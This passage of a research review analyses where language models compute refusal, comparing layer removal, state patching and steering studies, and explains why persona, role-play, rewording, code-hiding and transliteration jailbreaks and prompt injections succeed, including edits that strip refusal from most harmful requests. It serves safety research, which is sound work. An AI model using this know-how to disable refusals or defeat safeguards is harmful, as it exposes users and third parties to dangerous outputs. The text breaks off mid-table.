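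Kwon found two cases in which searching replies for refusal phrases gave a misleading result. When the harm direction restored only some refusals, many of the other replies were harmless evasions that contained no refusal phrase, so the search understated how safe the model had become. When Kwon removed all the attention layers, refusal phrases disappeared because the model produced the same string of nonsense for every prompt, harmful or not.

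## At which layers does replacement change the decision?

Researchers who have mapped refusal layer by layer disagree about where it happens. In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, Zhao and colleagues place the safety mechanism in layers 2 to 12. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, finds the effect of preference training about halfway through a smaller Llama model. Nguyen and colleagues find the largest effects close to the output in three other models. The studies used different models and prompts, but much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how they edited the models. Even in the same model, removing a layer, replacing a state and shifting a state along a direction can have their largest effects at different layers.

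### Three maps of one network

As an example, an invented four-layer network processes a harmful request followed by one formatting token. Its reply depends on the final state at that token. Layer 1 marks the request as harmful, and layer 2 copies the mark to the formatting token. Layer 3 uses the copy to raise a refusal value from 0 to 2. Layer 4 does something unrelated. The network refuses if the final refusal value is above 1.

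An experimenter now tries three edits at each layer. The first removes the layer, so it adds nothing to the residual stream. The second replaces the last position's state with the one from a harmless run, where the mark and the refusal value are both 0. The third subtracts 2 from the refusal value at the last position.

| Layer | Layer removed | Last state replaced after the layer | Refusal value shifted after the layer |
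|---|---|---|---|
| 1: marks the request | Complies | Refuses | Complies |
| 2: copies the mark | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| 3: raises the refusal value | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| 4: unrelated | Refuses | Complies | Complies |

Removal changes the decision at layers 1 to 3, because refusal depends on all three. Replacement changes it at layers 2 to 4. Replacement fails after layer 1 because layer 2 then copies the mark in from the request, which the experimenter did not edit. It succeeds after layer 4 even though that layer plays no part in refusal. The shift changes the decision at every layer, since no later layer undoes it. An experimenter who used only one of these edits could report that refusal happens early, late or across the whole network, depending on the edit.

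### Where harmful and harmless prompts diverge

One of the best-known layer-by-layer studies, *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), reports that a small set of neighbouring layers in the middle of a model is crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. The researchers began by recording the last token's state at every layer for 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions. They then compared the cosine similarity of states from two harmless questions with that of states from one harmless and one harmful question. Both kinds of pair were about equally similar in the first few layers, but a gap opened in the middle layers and later levelled off.

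According to Baek's seminar slides on *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, the researchers also examined untuned versions of the models, except for Phi-3, which has no public one. They concluded that the layers emerge from safety training. But a chat model differs from its untuned version in other ways too, such as having learned to follow instructions, so this comparison can't show that safety training is the cause. The gap also has the same limitation as any probe, because the model may not use that difference until a later layer.

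The second stage did intervene, but on the model's weights. The researchers multiplied all the weights in a candidate range of layers by a constant and counted how many of 731 harmless questions the model refused. These questions contained alarming words, as in "How to kill a Python process?". If scaling up one more layer increased the refusals, the researchers added that layer to the range. Baek lists the resulting ranges as layers 6 to 14 for Llama-2-7B, 6 to 12 for Llama-3-8B, 6 to 11 for Gemma-2B and 11 to 15 for Phi-3-mini. The researchers proposed freezing these layers during later fine-tuning, so the exact borders would determine which layers are still trained.

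Li, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated the first stage with nine further sets of harmful questions in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* They found the gap again, with the same three phases at almost the same depths. In the second stage, they couldn't reproduce the original refusal counts or the borders. The code for judging refusals wasn't available, so they used GPT-4 as a judge and compared its judgments with human labels on 100 answers per model. Cohen's kappa was between 0.88 and 0.98.

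A different judge might explain why the counts didn't match, but not why the borders changed with the questions when the judge stayed the same. With two new sets of harmless questions, refusals in Llama-2 rose to several peaks, with upper borders at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29. The candidate upper borders for Llama-3 were layers 13, 16 and 28. Phi-3 had no clear border with the new questions.

Li and colleagues also tested methods that select individual weights or neurons. They measured overlap as the number of components chosen with all ten datasets divided by the number chosen with at least one. For a method that selects neurons, the overlap was 0.48 to 0.62 across four models, but it fell to between 0.14 and 0.19 when they excluded neurons that also mattered for ordinary questions. The finding that the states diverge across a broad middle region is therefore much more reliable than any list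 of the layers or neurons that make up the safety mechanism.

### Removing layers

Zhao and colleagues built a framework that compares edits to tokens, neurons, layers and hidden states (which they call representations). They tested three safety-trained models with 500 harmful requests that the models had refused and 1,000 jailbreaks that had succeeded. Half of the jailbreaks came from GCG, an automated search that tends to add odd strings to a request, and half from AutoDAN, which produces more fluent text. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was harmful. The table shows the share of harmful replies after each edit.

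| Edit | Before | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token blanked, GCG | 100% | 26.6% | 30.4% | 24.2% |
| One token blanked, AutoDAN | 100% | 72.0% | 64.4% | 68.6% |
| Neighbouring layers removed | 0% | 92.8% | 91.4% | 92.6% |
| Selected neurons set to zero | 0% | 46.8% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| States shifted at all layers | 0% | 92.8% | 94.2% | 96.0% |

The rows aren't directly comparable. For tokens and layers, the researchers tried many edits on each prompt and counted the prompt as changed if any of them worked. For neurons and states, they made one combined edit.

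This rule makes high figures easier to reach. A 32-layer model has 30 places from which to remove three neighbouring layers. If each removal had an independent 8% chance of producing a harmful reply, the share of prompts that changed at least once would be

1 − 0.92³⁰ ≈ 0.92

or about the figure in the table, although no single removal worked often. Real removals at neighbouring places aren't independent, so this is only an illustration. It does show that the 92.8% is not the success rate of removing any particular set of layers.

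A better guide is how often each layer belonged to a group whose removal worked. In Llama-2-7B, layer 2 was in such a group for about 76% of the harmful requests. The figure dropped sharply from layer 3 to layer 5, then declined more slowly, and was close to zero after layer 13. Random damage would not obviously explain such a steep drop. GPT-4o also judged the replies harmful, so Llama-2-7B still understood the requests well enough to answer them.

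The slope supports the claim that refusal in Llama-2-7B depends on the early layers, but it doesn't show that the decision to refuse happens there. In the invented network, removing layer 1 prevented the refusal even though the refusal value didn't rise until layer 3. Llama-2-7B's early layers may similarly detect something that the decision in later layers depends on.

### Shifting states

The representation edit that Zhao and colleagues test is a form of steering, although they define such edits as replacements. They compute the direction from the average harmful state to the average harmless one, then add a multiple of it to each state. They also repeat this edit and the neuron edit in three separate groups of layers in Llama-2-7B.

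| Layers edited | Harmful replies after setting neurons to zero | Harmful replies after shifting states |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46.8% | 92.8% |
| 2 to 8 | 10.8% | 66.8% |
| 12 to 18 | 8.0% | 58.4% |
| 22 to 28 | 0.4% | 54.8% |

The paper takes both columns as support for early-to-middle layers, but they differ greatly. Setting neurons to zero had almost no effect in the late group, while shifting states there still worked on more than half of the requests. With 500 requests, the 3.6-point difference between the middle and late groups could easily be due to chance, though the 12-point difference between early and late is less likely to be.

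The paper also reports that each group alone kept 66.8% to 72% of the full effect, but both numbers describe the early group. Its raw result was 66.8%, which is 72% of the full effect (66.8/92.8). The middle and late groups kept 63% and 59% of the full effect.

An edit that pushes the state towards compliance wherever it is applied should produce a flat profile like this. The profile shows that later layers don't correct the push, but it is weak evidence of where the model normally decides. The main results don't include a random shift of the same size, so it is also unclear how much of the effect depends on the shift's direction. The neuron results are more informative about location, but they are incomplete. The three groups together cover 21 of the 32 layers, and their separate effects add up to 19.2%, far below the 46.8% for all layers. The difference could come from the other 11 layers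 or from redundancy between the groups.

A 2026 post replicating the single-direction experiment by Arditi and colleagues concludes that refusal is redundantly distributed and that no single layer is necessary. The replication computed a separate refusal direction for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and removed each one at its own layer. The model then stopped refusing 97% of 100 harmful requests. The figure was 98% when the removal skipped the layer whose direction had worked best by itself.

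The second result is weaker evidence for this than it seems. If neighbouring layers have similar refusal directions, the edit at the next layer removes most of what the skipped layer wrote into the residual stream. The experiment shows that the skipped layer's edit isn't needed when all the others remain. Testing whether the layer itself is necessary would require removing its contribution and leaving the other layers unedited.

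### Replacing whole states

Nguyen and colleagues used three methods to teach each of the untuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trained the model to imitate example answers. The second added written reasoning about whether the request was safe before each answer. The third, ORPO, used pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

On 2,000 jailbreak prompts, the models trained with ORPO gave the fewest harmful replies: 21.8% for Llama, 3.4% for Gemma and 18.8% for Qwen. After supervised fine-tuning, the figures were 47.8%, 44.2% and 35.3%. But the three ORPO models also each refused about a third of a set of harmless prompts that looked dangerous.

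The researchers tested which layers affect refusal by replacing hidden states in runs on harmful prompts with states from harmless ones, one layer at a time. Replacing states in the late layers had the largest effect for every model and training method they tested. This is almost unavoidable, because late states already contain the decision.

The curves are more informative before they peak. In Llama trained with supervised fine-tuning or ORPO, the effect was lowest at layer 12, then rose gradually. The researchers suggest that early layers recognise harm and that layers from 16 onwards carry out refusal. All but one of the nine models also showed a positive effect at the very first layer, which the researchers take as a sign that concepts of harm come from the original training. This early effect may have a simpler explanation, because replacing states at the first layer is close to editing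 the prompt.

The team then looked for the attention heads and MLPs behind these effects. In the table, components with positive numbers support refusal, and those with negative numbers work against it.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | With written reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One head in layer 30 stands out (−0.33) | The MLP in layer 31 dominates (+0.90) | Spread over many MLPs |
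| Gemma-2-9B | Even across components (+0.24 to +0.47) | Uneven, led by the MLPs in layers 39 (−0.44) and 37 (+0.25) | Even across components (+0.24 to +0.47) |
| Qwen3-8B | Late MLPs support refusal | The MLP in layer 31 works against it (−0.36) | The MLP in layer 32 leads (+0.48) |

Two models with the same architecture can refuse through different components, depending on how developers trained them. In all three models, supervised fine-tuning and ORPO produced refusal directions that were more similar to each other than to the direction produced by training on written reasoning.

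There are two reasons for caution about the details. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so its training set had 11,179 prompts while the other methods had 20,000, and some of the differences between the methods may come from the data. The search for components covered only the five layers with the largest replacement effects, which were late layers, so it could only find circuits in late layers.

Some rankings were also unstable. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the rank correlation between component rankings was 0.93 for Gemma trained with reasoning, but only 0.45 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.39 after ORPO. In two supposedly identical runs of the Gemma ORPO model, 18 of the 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance.

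The same study has evidence that the best layers for steering differ from the best layers for replacement. The researchers steered towards refusal at the five layers where harmful and harmless states differed most relative to their size, and separately at the five where replacement had the largest effect. In Gemma trained with reasoning, steering at the first set (layers 22 to 26) cut successful jailbreaks by 18.8 percentage points, while steering at the second, mostly later set cut them by 5.8. After supervised fine-tuning, the reductions were 8 and 4.6 points in Gemma, and 28.2 and 10.8 in Qwen.

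Steering Qwen at the first set of layers also made its scores on a general knowledge test collapse, so it may have given fewer harmful answers simply because it gave fewer useful ones. Gemma's scores stayed stable, so its results are better evidence. They fit the idea that steering towards refusal has more effect when there are still later layers to process the change.

### A late peak without a late decision

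*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a related decision and shows why a sharp late peak need not mark where a model decides. It examines prompt injection, in which text in the input tells a model to ignore its developer's instructions. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B the role of a customer service agent and 300 queries, some of which tried to make it abandon that role. When the model complied with an attack, they replaced the state at the last token of the prompt with an average from runs where it resisted. They also tried replacing only the layer's attention output or only its MLP output.

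| Layer (of 36) | Whole state: attacks resisted | Attention output only | MLP output only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 8 | 7.1% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 16 | 15.5% | 6.0% | 9.5% |
| 24 | 90.5% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 28 | 89.3% | 7.1% | 21.4% |
| 32 | 85.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 36 | 88.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% |

Most of what mattered at layer 24 was already in the residual stream when it reached the layer, so the whole-state column alone doesn't show that the model decides there. If layer 24 computed the decision, replacing what it adds should have had most of the effect, but neither part came close. Wen and colleagues therefore call layer 24 a leverage point and say that earlier layers build up the signal.

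The controls make it unlikely that the replacement simply disrupted the model. They used prompts that the model sometimes resisted and sometimes obeyed across randomly sampled replies. Without an edit, it resisted 57% of the time. Inserting the average resisting state at layer 24 raised this rate to 93%, while inserting the average complying state left it nearly unchanged at 54%. Random noise of matching size lowered it to 15%. But at layers 28 to 32, even the average complying state began to make the model resist, so the effect was less specific there.

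Replacements up to layer 18 had little effect, although a probe could tell attacks from ordinary queries with at least 80% accuracy at every layer, including the first. The researchers read this as a gap between recognising an attack and acting on it. But they replaced only the last token's state, which could explain at least part of the gap, because attention could bring information about the attack back in from earlier tokens, as layer 2 does in the invented network. The sharp rise in effect between layers 16 and 24 may therefore show when the relevant information has reached the last position. Earlier layers could have processed much of it elsewhere in the prompt.

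This would also help reconcile the late maps with the 2023 experiments on Llama-2, where replacements at a token just after the request already had strong effects at layers 5 to 15. A map of only the last position tends to miss computation at earlier tokens.

### Moving states from a tuned model into its base

Chaudhury's replacement tests what training changed. Llama-3.2-1B comes as a base model and as a version tuned to follow instructions, both with 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15. Chaudhury took 80 pairs of replies from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic, in which people had chosen the better of two replies for being helpful or harmless. The score was

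log p(preferred reply) − log p(rejected reply)

so it rises when a model favours the replies that people preferred. Chaudhury wrote the tuned model's states into the base model, one layer at a time. The score rose most around layer 8, and early and late layers had little effect.

Several controls came out as expected. Copying the base model's own states back in or inserting random noise had almost no effect. Mixing in more of the tuned state gave a larger gain, and states from the tuned model's run on the rejected reply lowered the score. Writing base states into the tuned model changed little, which Chaudhury interprets as a one-way flow of alignment information. It could equally mean that the tuned model's later layers compensate for the missing information, or that they handle base states differently.

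The weak effect of the late layers is puzzling. If the tuned model prefers the better replies, transferring its late states should transfer most of that preference, apart from any differences in the final step that produces the logits. Chaudhury doesn't report the tuned model's own score, so we can't calculate recovery or tell whether the peak at layer 8 exceeds the entire difference between the models. *Represented but misread* showed that such an overshoot is possible.

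Chaudhury also claims that the effect is low-rank, meaning that a few directions account for it. A reconstruction of the tuned states from only four components had an average effect of 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full states. The paper gives incompatible figures for how much of the states' variance those components explain, about 15% in the text and a ratio of 0.986 in the table. If 15% is right, a small part of the state produced the whole effect, which is surprising. If the ratio means 98.6%, the reconstruction was nearly identical to the original and would have preserved almost any effect.

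A third piece of evidence has a similar problem. Chaudhury used LASSO, a form of regression that sets the weights of unhelpful predictors to zero, to predict the gain from the distance between the two models' states at each layer. Only layer 8 kept a nonzero weight, which Chaudhury treats as confirmation of the peak. But the weight is −0.18, so a larger distance at layer 8 predicted a smaller gain. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a bigger change at this layer produces better-aligned behaviour.

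The paper also describes the tuned model's training inconsistently, as supervised in one place and as preference optimisation in another. The results come from one pair of small models and 80 pairs of replies, so the peak at layer 8 is best treated as a hypothesis about where tuning changes a model's preferences. The peak doesn't show which layers drive refusal, because the dataset mixes helpfulness with harmlessness and the score only compares two given replies. A more direct test of refusal would look for the transition depth, the shallowest layer at which inserting an intact model's states into a damaged one restores at least half of the refusal that can be restored.

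### Comparing the maps

The table sets each edit beside the conclusion it can support.

| Study | Intervention | Finding | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* | Compare states, then scale weights | States diverge in the middle layers; the exact borders did not replicate | Middle-layer states distinguish harmful from harmless prompts |
| Zhao and colleagues | Remove neighbouring layers | Mostly early layers, almost none after 13 of 32 | Refusal depends on work done in early layers |
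| Zhao and colleagues | Shift states along a direction | 66.8%, 58.4% and 54.8% for early, middle and late groups | A push can change the decision at any of these depths |
| 2026 replication on Llama-3.1-8B | Remove each layer's own direction, with and without the best layer | 97% and 98% stopped refusing | The edit at the best layer is unnecessary if the others remain |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Replace harmful states with harmless ones | Late peaks in three models | Late states contain the decision |
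| Wen and colleagues | Replace the last token's state | Sharp rise between layers 16 and 24 of 36 | The last state contains what the decision needs by layer 24 |
| Chaudhury | Write tuned states into the base model | Peak near layer 8 of 16 | Tuned states at that depth can change preferences in one pair of models |

Most of these findings are compatible. A model could detect harm in its early layers, separate harmful from harmless requests in the middle layers, and pass the result to the last token position some layers later. Removal would then identify the early layers as important, while whole-state replacement would identify the late ones.

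A map with no peak is harder to interpret. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, which studied facts, found no layer at which a single replacement clearly recovered the correct answer. The processing might have been spread over many layers, or the test might have missed a local site. According to the paper, telling these apart would require replacing several consecutive layers, editing along specific directions, and ablating with states from other inputs. A flat map of refusal would need the same tests.

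The evidence for a particular region is strongest in Llama-2-7B, which researchers have examined in several ways. Layer removal points to layers 2 to 12, and the original work on safety layers identified layers 6 to 14. In the 2023 experiments, replacing hidden states just after the request had strong effects at layers 5 to 15. The borders are unreliable, but all three ranges include layers 6 to 12, and the methods have different weaknesses. The late peaks in other models don't count against this region, because late replacements work no matter which layers formed the decision.

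## What do replacements show about why jailbreaks succeed?

A jailbreak could succeed because the model fails to detect that the disguised request is harmful, or because it detects the harm but this does not trigger a refusal. Replacement can help to separate these explanations when a researcher has a plain version of a request that the model refuses and a jailbroken version of the same request that it answers. The researcher copies states from the plain run into the jailbroken run and looks for where this restores the refusal.

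If a jailbreak works because the model fails to recognise the harm, the states at the words of the request should lack the signal that normally marks the request as harmful. Restoring that signal should bring back the refusal, because the later layers still work. If the model does recognise the harm, the signal is already present, so restoring it should change little. Bringing back the refusal would then require changing states further along, such as those at the formatting tokens between the request and the reply. Replacing the last token's state late in the network should work in both cases, because the replacement state already contains the decision to refuse.

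These predictions make sense only if harm and refusal are separate signals inside the model. Arditi and colleagues did not settle whether they are, because their single refusal direction could have represented either.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for signals of harmfulness and refusal at different tokens. They had noticed that chat models refused harmful requests much less often without the formatting tokens that normally follow a request. So they compared the hidden states at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

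Researchers computed two clusters of hidden states at both the end of the request and the end of the prompt, one from harmful requests that the model refused and one from harmless requests that it accepted. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model wrongly accepted were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it wrongly refused were closer to the harmless cluster. At the end of the prompt, this reversed, and the states grouped by whether the model went on to refuse or accept the request.

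The grouping is only a correlation, so the researchers also steered the models. They computed a harm direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. Their cosine similarity in Llama-2 was only about 0.1. But adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers couldn't tell from refusals whether the directions had different roles.

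Zhao, Huang and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" for harmful requests and "No" for harmless ones. The table shows the typical answers.

| Request | No edit | Harm direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

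The harmful requests give the clearer evidence, because adding the refusal direction changed the model's answer from "Certainly" to "No", which in this test means that the request is harmless. A direction that represented harm should not have had that effect. The harmless requests give weaker evidence. Their answer stayed "No", which the researchers take as a sign that the refusal direction did not change the model's judgement of harm. But "No" is also a typical refusing word, so the direction may simply have made it more likely. In a reply to a reader, Zhao confirmed that the "refusal rate" in this test is the rate of "No" answers.

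*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) also gives evidence for separate signals. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to break the states of two models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, into features. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they searched for the 20 features that most influenced refusal. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category's list, and the researchers called these refusal features. They called the rest harm features, assuming that these represent specific dangers such as violence or drugs.

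The researchers then multiplied the harm features by −3 and measured the refusal features at the end of the prompt. As a control, they did the same to 100 times as many randomly chosen features.

| Model | Features changed | Drop in refusal features | Drop in the probability of "I" as first word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Harm | 48% | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Random | 5% | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harm | 51% | 0.37 |
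| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 19% | 0.04 |

The harm features therefore help drive the refusal features, and a jailbreak could interfere with that link. The labels are less certain than the effect, because the researchers sorted the features by how widely they were shared and did not independently test what they mean.

### What changes when a jailbreak works

Yeo and colleagues also studied harmful requests paraphrased to look harmless, which both models answered about 70% of the time. They had GPT-4o rewrite these requests to make the harm explicit again, and kept the cases where the model refused the explicit version. In Gemma, the refusal features were 73% weaker for the paraphrased request than for the explicit one when the model answered the paraphrase, but only 18% weaker when it refused. In Llama, the figures were 40% and 10%.

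The harm features differed more between the models, with successful disguises weakening them by 49% in Gemma but only 10% in Llama. The jailbreaks seem to have worked partly because Gemma failed to recognize the harm, whereas Llama mostly recognized it but failed to act on it. Even in Gemma, most of the drop occurred at the formatting tokens at the end of the prompt, so the model may still have recognized the harm at the request itself.

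Jailbreaks also differ in which signals they suppress. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the states of successful jailbreaks extended along a harm direction and a refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B. Jailbreaks that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. Those that reworded the request suppressed the harm signal, and those that hid the request in code suppressed both. Once the model was writing its reply, the harm signal returned, though more weakly for requests hidden in code.

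These are measurements, not interventions, so they don't test what causes the model to answer. The reworded requests activated the refusal direction, yet the model answered them. Both signals were also strong while the model wrote harmful replies to the persona and reworded jailbreaks. A strong refusal signal evidently doesn't guarantee a refusal, so a weak one may not explain why a refusal is missing.

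*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* combines such measurements with replacement. The researchers placed harmful requests in four role-play templates and tested them on four models. The models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the requests without role play and 0% to 10.4% with it, averaged over the templates. Each harmful request was paired with a harmless one on the same topic. The researchers subtracted the average harmless state from the average harmful one, with and without role play, then calculated how much of the original difference remained under role play, where 1 means all of it.

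In the later layers of three models, when role play had defeated the refusal, 0.75 to 0.80 of the difference remained at the words of the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 remained just before the reply. When the model still refused, 0.26 to 0.30 remained just before the reply. This pattern is expected if the model recognises the harm but doesn't act on it.

For the Llama and Qwen models, the plain prompts included a system message and the role-play prompts did not, so the role play wasn't the only difference between them. Gemma had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern (0.80 at the request and 0.11 before the reply), so the system message probably doesn't explain everything.

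The researchers made the replacements in Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts that differed in a single component of the role play. They ran each request with and without the fictional scenario, then copied the outputs of three attention heads from the run without it into the run with it, only at the tokens just before the reply. On requests reserved for testing, harmful compliance fell by 56.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 49.6 to 62.6). Replacing the outputs of matched random groups of heads did not reproduce this drop. The closing instructions on how to answer, a different component, acted through other parts of the model, and replacing one MLP's output reduced their effect by 33.3 points.

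A cruder edit, which shifted the states towards their average without the scenario, also restored refusals but was much less specific. It raised refusals of the harmless counterparts by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. An edit that makes a model refuse almost any request gives little information about why a jailbreak worked.

### How refusal moves along the prompt

If recognition and refusal occur at different tokens, the effect of a replacement should depend on its position in the prompt, even without a jailbreak. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* tested this with 160 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers copied states from the harmful run into the harmless one, at either the token just after the harmful word or the final token of the prompt.

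In Llama, replacing the token after the harmful word across three layers produced refusals more than 60% of the time at best, compared with about 30% for the final token. When the researchers replaced six tokens at once, the six counted back from the end did slightly better, but the prompts were short, so those six often included the token after the harmful word. Across 40 pairs, the further a token was from the harmful word, the deeper the layers where replacing it worked. The researchers call this pattern a refusal trajectory.

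Some researchers have concluded that the final state contains a weakened refusal signal. Another possibility is that a state inserted at the final token, as in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, has less opportunity to affect the reply. In those experiments, some replies after patching began with "I'm", as a refusal would, but continued with "happy".

None of these replacements involved a jailbreak, so they show only where refusal can arise in ordinary prompts. But when a jailbreak appends text to an unchanged request, the added text can't alter any hidden state at the tokens before it, because attention passes information only forward. Those states are the same as in the run without the added text, so copying them from one run to the other would have no effect. The model therefore still recognises whatever it would have recognised while reading the request alone, and the refusal must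 fail at the added text or later.

Results from Yeo and colleagues fit this argument. Adding text after the request to reframe it weakened the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one Gemma example, a single added word caused a large drop in these features, and reversing the harm features then had much less effect than it did without the word. This suggests that the word had already cut off much of the harm features' influence on refusal. The argument doesn't extend to jailbreaks that reword the request or put a story in front of it, because these can change the states at the request.

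### Restoring one concept at a time

For jailbreaks in general, a researcher has to restore states and see what happens. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, try to do this with as few changes as possible, and separately for each jailbreak. Their method, LOCA, uses a sparse autoencoder to divide hidden states into concepts. It works as follows:

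1. Pair a harmful request that the model refused with a jailbroken version that it answered.
2. Match the tokens of the two prompts. The jailbroken version is often much longer, so LOCA repeats the plain request's states until the lengths agree, or skips some if it is shorter. The formatting tokens after the request are identical and match one to one.
3. Compare the two runs' probabilities for the first token of the reply. LOCA measures the gap with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are the same.
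4. For every token and every concept, estimate how much the gap would shrink if the concept had its value from the plain run.
5. Make the single most helpful change, recompute the gap and repeat from step 4. Stop when the first token matches the one that began the refusal.

The estimate in step 4 is

change in gap ≈ (g·v) × (v·h_s − v·h_t)

where v is the concept's direction, h_s is the plain run's state, h_t is the jailbroken run's state, and g is the gradient, which measures how quickly the gap changes as the state moves. Suppose the gap shrinks by 0.4 for each unit of some concept, and the concept's value is 3 in the plain run but 0.5 in the jailbroken one. Restoring it should change the gap by −0.4 × 2.5 = −1. In 200 Llama cases, the estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the actual changes, with the largest errors at layer 3.

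Repeating the estimate matters because concepts can overlap. If two concepts have the same effect, a method that ranks every change only once may select both, even though the second adds little after the first.

Kumar and Ahuja drew their test cases from a collection of 10,800 attacks generated with 35 jailbreak methods. They kept those where the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak, and allowed up to 20 changes in each.

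| Model | Eligible cases | Where refusal generally returned | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 225 | By layer 7 | 6 to 8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 438 | From layer 36 | 9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 334 | By layer 10 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 222 | Layer 22 | 10 |

The Gemma-3 experiment covered only 140 of the 438 cases because computing power was limited. The caption for the main comparison mentions 50 requests, so the exact number used for the averages is unclear.

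Kumar and Ahuja compared LOCA with two earlier ways of choosing features, one from Yeo and colleagues and one from Daniel Lee, Eric Breck and Andy Arditi, after adapting both to this task. Both usually failed to restore refusal, even with 20 changes. Both average the gradient over all tokens and rank the changes only once. Versions of LOCA with the same limitations also performed worse than the full method on Gemma-2, so these two differences probably explain much of the gap.

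"Refusal" in these results means only that the first token matched. In 10% of the Llama pairs, the refusal and the jailbroken reply already began with the same word, for instance because the model declined in its first sentence and then answered anyway. LOCA has almost nothing to correct there. The researchers also had a classifier judge complete replies in 50 Llama cases, and LOCA left fewer successful jailbreaks than the other methods at every layer. But those replies were generated after all 20 changes, so the test doesn't show that six or eight are enough for a complete refusal.

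At layer 3 of Llama, LOCA mostly selected tokens in the request. By layer 15, it had shifted towards punctuation and the formatting tokens after the request, which roughly matches the refusal trajectory. But the layer 3 changes are only weak evidence that recognition failed, because restoring concepts at the request tokens that early is close to restoring the original wording.

### One jailbreak with two explanations

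Kumar and Ahuja examine one case in detail. The jailbreak told Llama it was in a special mode with fewer restrictions, and the model then answered a request about obtaining weapons illegally. The table lists in order every change LOCA made at each of two layers.

| Layer | Token | What usually activates the concept | Change | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Formatting before the reply | Harmful chat requests | +1.50 | 0.77 |
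| 11 | Punctuation in the prompt | Requests for code | −1.48 | 0.04 |
| 3 | Word in the jailbreak's instructions | Generic text | −0.79 | 4.03 |
| 3 | Formatting before the reply | Newsletters, logins and website cookies | −0.39 | 2.71 |
| 3 | Punctuation in the prompt | Text about chemical companies | −0.87 | 0.99 |
| 3 | Punctuation in the prompt | Text about chemical companies | −1.20 | 0.77 |
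| 3 | Formatting after the request | Harmless chat questions | +0.70 | 0.40 |

The changes at layer 11 have a plausible explanation. The jailbreak suppressed a concept linked to harmful requests, and the special mode made the prompt resemble a request for code. The changes at layer 3 are hard to explain. The last change, which restored the refusal, strengthened a concept associated with harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja say they have probably misinterpreted that concept.

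Both sets restored the same refusal. They could reflect two stages of one process, but the experiment doesn't show that they are connected. Each label also summarizes only the text that activates its concept most strongly, and the concept may play a different role in an unusual prompt like this one.

### Does the restored state have to come from the same request?

LOCA copies states from the plain version of a request into the jailbreak version. It worked about as well when Kumar and Ahuja matched the tokens of the two versions at random, which is a reason to doubt that the copied state restores something specific to that request that the jailbreak had removed. They suggest that most tokens of a plainly harmful request carry a similar safety signal, so nearly any of them can supply it.

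Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, tested ten models on requests rewritten in a different script or with digits in place of letters. For each model and type of rewriting, Bin Safi copied the hidden state at the final token of the original request into the model's run on the rewritten version, one layer at a time. The controls were states from an unrelated harmful request and from a harmless one, and a replacement that changed nothing.

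Bin Safi set the rule for interpreting the results in advance. If the matching request restored refusal by at least 25 percentage points more than the control, this would be taken to mean that the state contained something specific to that request. A difference below 10 points would count against this. At the layer where the matching request worked best, 27 of the 30 combinations fell below 10 points and none reached 25. Even when Bin Safi chose the layer with the largest difference, only two combinations passed, each with fewer than 11 usable cases. The inserted state seems to have carried a general tendency to refuse harmful requests. In Kwon's experiments in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, even an average harmless state could restore refusal.

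The same study shows that the two explanations of jailbreaks don't cover every case where a model stops refusing. Qwen3-4B refused 94% of the harmful requests in Arabic script but only 5% when they were written in Latin letters. It still identified the meaning of the rewritten requests 78.5% of the time in a multiple-choice test, compared with 25% for guessing. Across all ten models, 64.2% of replies to these rewritten requests were off topic, and only 5% addressed the request without refusing. The models mostly hadn't processed the request's meaning while replying, although they could recover it when asked. A test that counts only refusals would have recorded the off-topic replies as successful jailbreaks.

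### What a small set of changes explains

Even a small, carefully controlled set of changes can mislead researchers about why a jailbreak works. Suppose a model subtracts a signal for harmless context from a signal for harm, and refuses if the result is at least 2. A jailbreak weakens the harm signal by 1 and strengthens the context signal by 1.

| Run | Harm | Harmless context | Result | Reply |
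|---|---|---|---|---|
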